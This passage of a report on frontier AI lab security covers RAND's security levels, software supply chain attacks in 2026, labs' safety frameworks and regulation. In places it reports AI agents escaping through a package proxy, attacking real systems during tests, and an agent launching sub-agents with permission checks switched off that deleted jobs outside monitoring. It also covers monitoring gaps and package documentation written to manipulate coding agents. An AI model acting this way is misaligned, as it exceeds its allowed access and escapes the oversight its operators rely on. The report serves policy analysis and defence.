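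### Installing an agent framework under SL5

Suppose a researcher on this network wants to try LangGraph. The usual one-line install command fails because the network can't reach PyPI. Someone has to download LangGraph and all its dependencies elsewhere and put them in the staging area. If the scan flags one of them, the researcher has to wait for a decision.

Once the packages are inside, the researcher can use LangGraph fairly freely in a confined environment, but would need the lab's approval to run it elsewhere on the network. Running it inside a Weight Enclave would be much harder, because the lab would have to test and sign all the code. If LangGraph had 200 dependencies and a reviewer spent two hours on each, the review would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Each new release would require more review.

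But the researcher would rarely need to do this. LangGraph only has to send requests to a model and receive answers, which the draft allows systems outside an enclave to do. So the framework and its dependencies can run outside the enclave, away from the weights.

The researcher would lose more from having no outside connections. The agent couldn't search the web, open an issue on GitHub or email a colleague at another company. A gateway such as LiteLLM would have little use, because there would be no outside providers to reach.

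The same isolation would have stopped most of the credential-stealing malware of 2026 from sending keys to its author. The staging area is a more likely weak point. It does a similar job to the package proxy that OpenAI's agents escaped through. Physical separation should make the staging area harder to escape through, but it doesn't prevent a harmful package from getting in.

### Research secrets are harder to isolate

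The techniques and know-how behind a model are more scattered than its weights, which are a set of files that a lab can lock away. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's scale to these secrets. They note that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. At that rate, a lab with methods two years ahead of a rival's needs only an eighth as much computing power for the same result.

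The researchers identified 44 ways to steal such insights and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to defend against the same five classes of attacker. These supplement the levels for weights. A lab could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights.

Insights are hard to isolate because they exist in documents, messages, people's memories and code on developers' machines. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the part they need. ISL1 and ISL2 are close to ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds separate network segments, supply chain checks and formal rules for classifying information. At ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab to need isolated facilities, compartmentalised supply chains, and limits on remote work, travel and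 communication.

Compartmentalisation makes agents less useful because an agent is usually more helpful the more it can read. Suppose a lab gives one coding agent access to a whole team's source code, experiment results and messages. The agent's saved conversations could then contain a summary of what the team tried, what failed and why. Someone who copied those conversations might learn more about the lab's methods than from months of watching individual researchers, without accessing the weights. To prevent this, the lab would need separate agents, credentials and logs for each compartment.

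OpenAI's TanStack incident was much closer to a theft of insights than to a theft of weights. The company found no sign that the attackers had reached its intellectual property, but a thief may only need to read an insight to steal it, so the logs may show little more than someone opening a file.

Technical controls can't solve the whole problem. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that every class of attacker, including amateurs, had a good chance of exploiting human weaknesses. For example, an employee can leak an idea by saying too much at a conference.

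### Placing the attackers of 2026

RAND's scale rates operations rather than groups, so a capable group's random attacks belong in OC2, even if the group could do more by concentrating on one target. The placements in the table are rough estimates based on public facts, not RAND's own.

| Attacker | What it did | Likely class | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP | Poisoned Trivy and, through it, LiteLLM | OC2 or OC3 | The attacks were broad, but the group moved quickly from one project to the next |
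| Lapsus$ | Threatened to publish Mercor's data | OC3 | It may have got the data from TeamPCP |
| North Korean hackers | Poisoned Axios | OC3, perhaps OC4 | They had a government behind them but used a fairly simple method |
| Famous Chollima | Wrote package documentation to persuade AI coding agents | OC2 or OC3 | The evidence comes mainly from one security company |
| Possibly MuddyWater | Attacked critical infrastructure through Langflow and other software | OC3, perhaps OC4 | Investigators did not firmly identify the group |

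TeamPCP is hard to place because it achieved more than its apparent resources would suggest. It poisoned widely used software instead of choosing one victim, which points to OC2. But it also turned one stolen credential into a chain of compromises, which takes organisation. Lapsus$ is easier to place because RAND includes famous criminal hacking groups in OC3 and lists earlier Lapsus$ break-ins at Microsoft and the login company Okta among its examples.

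A good criminal group could have carried out the North Korean hackers' Axios attack, so it is a poor measure of what the North Korean government can do. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, enough for far more ambitious work. Similarly, the possible MuddyWater campaign used only publicly known flaws, although its choice of targets suggests a government's interests.

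None of these looks like an OC5 operation, but there may still have been some. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

AI makes the scale less certain. RAND defined the classes by people, skill and money, and estimated what each could do in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, and an agent one researcher was testing accidentally broke into WorkOS. A small criminal group with agents like these might do things RAND expected only from a larger group or a government. A lab that built its defences for OC3 in 2024 may therefore need stronger ones to stop the same criminals now.

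### Should SL3 have been enough?

If most of these operations belonged in OC3 or lower, a lab at SL3 should probably have stopped them. But RAND designed its levels to prevent the theft of weights, and no one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's weights in 2026. SL3 is meant to keep the weights out of reach even when attackers get onto an employee's computer, as they sometimes will. OpenAI's two infected devices are consistent with this but don't show which level OpenAI had reached.

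SL3 looks weaker at keeping malicious packages out. Its software inventory would have helped only after the attack, and its list of forbidden software would not have included Axios, because it was a reputable library until that day. Pinning and a waiting period would have been much more useful, but RAND lists neither. The closest requirement is that a lab compare the software protecting its weights with a trusted reference copy, which doesn't cover ordinary developer tools.

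SL3 requires a lab to confirm that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach its sensitive material is as secure as the lab itself. If labs had applied this rule strictly, they would have examined Mercor's security before the breach. They would also have had to reject Axios, because an attacker with one maintainer's account could publish a new version. But a lab that rejected every library with this weakness would have to give up much of the software it uses. In practice, it would probably check its paid suppliers and make exceptions for libraries maintained by volunteers.

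A lab that fully meets SL3 shouldn't expect to stop every criminal group, since RAND says only that such a system "can likely thwart" them. RAND gives no percentage for "likely", but as an illustration, if the lab stops 90% of serious attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Frontier labs are attractive enough targets to face many attempts.

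### Would any lab adopt SL5?

An AI company seems unlikely to choose SL5, because its researchers would lose internet access, phones and much of the software they know while competitors kept all three. Organisations that find a security rule too painful often adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. RAND's own benchmark shows hints of this, describing a "completely isolated" network but allowing outside connections for critical production work.

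The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about whether the effort would be worthwhile. Some thought SL3's measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading government. If the second group is right, a lab could accept all these restrictions and still have its model stolen.

The task force replies that labs don't have to work this way yet. It wants them to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to, with the infrastructure ready by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. Before making that decision, a lab would prepare only the things it can't get quickly. For example, chip makers have to design security features into a processor before they manufacture it. If the lab never needs SL5, it will have wasted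 some money, but its researchers will have worked normally.

This works well for chips and buildings but less well for software. Suppose a lab uses 5,000 outside packages and a careful review of each takes two days. That is 10,000 days of work, so finishing in six months (about 125 working days) would take 80 full-time reviewers, who would also have to replace whatever failed. AI could do much of this work, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to fool AI reviewers. Reducing dependencies therefore belongs on the list of things to start early, but the first draft mostly leaves it out.

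Timing is another problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. If either is right, labs could face the situation SL5 is mainly meant for before the infrastructure is ready. Switching on SL5 also can't undo an earlier theft. An attacker who had already hidden something in the lab's software might end up inside the isolated network, unable to send anything out but still able to sabotage research.

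The objection is strong against adopting all of SL5 but much weaker against adopting parts of it. For example, keeping agent frameworks off the machines that read the weights should inconvenience researchers little, because a framework can do its job from other machines. SL3 already goes partway by limiting outside code near the weights. A lab could take this step now without deciding whether it will ever want the rest of SL5.

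### The case for government help

Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies won't invest enough in security on their own. One reason is that a company suffers only part of the harm from a successful attack. If a foreign government planted a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits would be unaffected. The other reason is that the labs compete so closely that spending heavily on security could cause one to fall behind.

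Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national effort, much of it focused on outside software. The National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA would develop better ways to audit the software that AI companies use and its dependencies, and share these methods with the labs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, would look for ways to replace insecure dependencies with verified ones without breaking the programs that rely on them. The Department of Commerce would map AI supply chains, including open-source software. Nevo also wants the government to help build highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

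The case for public money seems strongest for open-source software. Competing labs often rely on the same packages, so one thorough audit could protect all of them, but no lab has much reason to pay for its competitors' security. A lab has more reason to pay for its own data centres because it can keep most of the benefit.

However, the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret, and labs might doubt that it would tell them everything. Government systems are not always safer either; RAND points out that the attack on the software company SolarWinds affected both the Pentagon and CISA.

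The US government took a smaller step in July 2026, when NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It gives operators recommendations, whereas Nevo wants government agencies to do some of the work themselves.

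## What labs have committed to and what governments ask

RAND and the SL5 Task Force can only make recommendations. A lab's own commitments are in its safety framework, which it writes, publishes and can rewrite. Most of these frameworks consist of promises to add certain protections once the lab's models can do certain dangerous things. Those protections usually include securing the model weights.

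The table compares what five labs have written about security. Labs revise these documents often, so each row gives the date of the version it describes. The four from labs other than Anthropic are from 2025 and may have changed since.

| Lab and document | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Third-party software | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) and its Risk Reports | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders | Governments that target it specifically, about ten groups with similar resources, insiders who can get access to weight systems | Yes, as one of six routes of attack | Audits and paid testers; full outside review of a Risk Report only in some cases |
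| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No list | No list | Yes, among its security controls | Independent security audits among its controls |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Depends on the model, from about RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Those above the chosen level | Only through RAND's levels | No promise of an outside security audit |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | No list, but promises protection against hacking and theft for risky models | No list | Not specifically | Outside experts help assess risks, not security |
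| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" | Governments, by implication | Not specifically | May show unredacted documents to qualified outsiders |

If a lab doesn't say which attackers it intends to stop, it is hard to hold accountable for a breach, because it may never have promised to stop that attacker. Google DeepMind's security levels are clearer but conditional. The company wrote that strong security at one lab loses much of its value if other labs don't match it.

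None of the five makes a specific promise about agent frameworks, pinning or waiting periods. Anthropic has come closest. Its online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 to inventory all its software, scan every incoming package and require provenance metadata for each. The company called these plans non-binding. By May 2025, it listed dependency scanning and package verification among the measures it had taken. The provenance rule alone would not have blocked the poisoned TanStack packages, because their provenance was genuine.

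### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic has published the most about its security, including its reasons for narrowing its promises. Its ASL-3 standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, which it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard.

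The ASL-3 standard still covers most of the attackers behind the supply chain compromises of 2026. It covers criminal groups such as TeamPCP. It is also supposed to withstand broad government attacks, such as the North Korean compromise of Axios, which hit everyone who installed it. An outsider who infects an employee's laptop is presumably covered too, since the exclusion seems to be about employees who steal.

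Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the amendment in its changelog. The main danger ASL-3 addressed was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a widely shared way of bypassing the safeguards than from theft of the model's weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees added little to the risk.

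The first reason holds if a thief keeps the model private. If someone posted the weights online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, everybody could get an unguarded copy. The second reason is also weak, because one thief is enough. Anthropic called the amendment minor, but the company narrowed the standard eight days before having to meet it, which raises the suspicion that the old version was too hard.

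The standard is also unclear about how it treats employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which hold copies of Claude's weights on their machines. Anthropic requires these partners to guard against their own insiders, but its list of covered attackers mentions only "internal employees".

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other labs did. Anthropic (2026) said the ASL-3 protections had been manageable but those for later levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

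Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy recommends security of roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic lists this as a task for the industry and says it can't commit to it alone. It justified the change partly by pointing to SL5, which is a level higher than anything the policy recommends. Its own plan for models that could automate AI research includes "moonshot" security research projects, which it had launched by April.

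There are two exceptions, in which Anthropic promises to delay development. If it were clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it would delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. It would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong protections and Anthropic's were weaker.

Tying a lab's security to what its competitors do makes more sense when the labs' models are similar. If three labs have equally dangerous models, a thief can steal from the least secure one, so expensive security at another achieves little. But if one lab is a year ahead, its weights are the ones worth stealing, and its security matters whatever the others do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that admitting limits is better than retaining commitments a lab won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies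 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The risk report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy in force at the time keeps the ASL names for existing protections and drops them for future levels, where Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Some accounts say the report retired the names, which is only partly right. The report still describes Anthropic's weight security as ASL-3, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

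The excluded attackers were much the same as before. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet keep out governments that chain together previously unknown flaws. It expects defense to get harder as it adds computing sites with uneven security and as attackers get better models. It also expects stealing a model to become more tempting as labs close the easier ways of misusing or copying it through its public service.

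The report also described a failure at suppliers in April, when contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. They could use the models for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. This is probably the vendor incident the press reported in the spring. After its models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

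### Are the labs at SL3?

People who follow lab security often put the leading labs at roughly SL3, though others put them lower. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, put its fictional leading lab at SL2 in early 2026.

Both figures are estimates based on labs' own statements and publicly known incidents rather than tests, because there seems to be no published audit of any lab against RAND's scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards despite their similar names.

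The best evidence for SL3 is that Anthropic designed its protections for roughly the attackers in RAND's third class and has described controls that fit that level, such as two-person approval. Anthropic's admission about governments also makes SL4 unlikely for any lab, though it can't know its competitors' defences in detail.

RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but ASL-3 excludes the insiders best placed to steal the weights. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which is more worrying because RAND rules that out even at SL2. She didn't name the companies, and the practice may have ended. The best-protected labs are probably aiming for roughly SL3, and a typical lab probably falls short of it.

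### The EU's law and its code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. The Act doesn't define "adequate" in much detail, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the Act.

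Signatories to the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders as well as outside criminals. ASL-3's exclusion of some insiders is hard to reconcile with this requirement, although Anthropic says separate documents address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. The code also covers protecting unreleased weights and testing whether the security works. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework that smaller developers can adapt, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

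OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to tell how closely it will look at a lab's dependencies.

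### American laws and international advice

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important binding American law in this area. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027. Anthropic thinks voluntary policies like its own helped shape such laws.

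SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a lab discovered that a spy had copied a frontier model and was running it without causing death or injury, it would not have to report the theft under this part of the law.

The federal government has mostly relied on advice, such as NIST's draft on AI data centres. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring federal agencies to collect from software suppliers a standard statement that they had developed their products securely. Agencies may still ask for the statement, or for an inventory of a product's components.

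In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its models' attacks during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether the three incidents the company had found among 141,006 test runs were the only ones. A fourth became public in September. The office also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its first letter. A letter from an individual member of Congress can't force a company to answer.

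In March 2026 several national cyber agencies co-signed guidance that treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as parts of one AI supply chain. The guidance is not binding, but a deployer without a security team could use it as a checklist when choosing suppliers, and a customer could write parts of it into a contract.

### Who has to report a poisoned package

Most reporting rules depend on what an attack did rather than how the attacker got in. If a malicious package steals personal data from a company in the EU, the company usually has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. A company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. If the same package steals only an AI provider key and some source code, a private company may not have to tell anyone.

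The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and devices sold in the EU, comes closest to addressing supply chain compromise directly. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents affecting their products, with a first warning within 24 hours. These include incidents that could put malicious code into a product or onto its users' systems.

The reporting duty could well apply to labs, because they distribute desktop apps and coding tools. The March attack that put OpenAI's app-signing certificate at risk looks like the kind of incident the law is meant to cover, but it happened before the duty began. LiteLLM's October release came afterward, so the company may have had to report it if it sells its paid version in the EU. The law largely leaves out free software that nobody sells, including many of the packages labs depend on.

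CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, names supply chain compromise and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It covers only critical infrastructure, and its duties depend on a rule that CISA had not finished by the start of 2026.

| Measure | Does it bind? | What it asks of labs | What it means for deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Yes | Adequate security and reports of serious incidents | Little, unless they change a model so much that they become its developer |
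| EU code of practice | Only advises, though signatories accept its terms | Name the attackers; report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | Nothing directly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Report severe incidents in products sold in the EU | Applies if they sell software themselves |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Report breaches of personal data | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Publish and follow a security plan; report the worst incidents | Nothing directly |
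| Joint guidance of March 2026 | Only advises | Check suppliers, software and data | The same |
| NIST's draft on data centres | Only advises | Close gaps in data centre security | Relevant only if they run such centres |

Deployers in some industries have stricter duties. For instance, a law separate from the AI rules requires EU banks to manage the risks from their technology suppliers and report major incidents. This makes a bank's model gateway a regulated risk, even though the AI rules barely mention gateways.

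### How much labs should disclose

Some details of a lab's defences would help a thief. Someone who knew Anthropic's outgoing rate limit, for example, could plan to copy a model slowly enough to avoid an alarm. In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of its ten main security controls without identifying the six. It also removed descriptions of simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data, which is sensible because the monitoring covers models too.

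Outsiders can't judge the controls when caveats are redacted, because a redacted caveat might concern one old server or every machine in the company. LiteLLM had a recent outside audit report while its leaked master key still worked, so even a genuine certificate can be poor evidence about the flaw that matters.

Much of the information outsiders need would be of little use to an attacker, especially after the lab has fixed the problem. ai.rud.is found the incident descriptions the most useful part of the August report. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company found out only because of the deletions. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its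 own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

Other labs can learn from this case, and from the monitoring rates, without seeing how Anthropic's network is laid out. Anthropic disclosed that it checked only 0.2% of the kind of internal traffic in which its models' attacks on real systems had occurred. That figure might encourage an attacker, but it also gives customers and regulators something specific to ask about.

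A lab can get some of both by showing the full version to a few outsiders who then publish their opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, whose reviewers had access to private material, found that this part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. That review was not about security, but a METR employee separately spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

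Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and has redactions serious enough to keep readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, decide whether the redactions are that serious. The trust can also request a review at any time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time. A yearly outside check of the policy covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

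Reviewers also need good security, because a full list of a lab's weaknesses may be nearly as valuable to a thief as access to its systems. In July Anthropic stopped giving the completely unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and now promises it to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. To limit the risk of theft, it may be better to have two or three well-protected reviewers read the full report than to send it to a dozen organisations, any of which could be breached as Mercor was.
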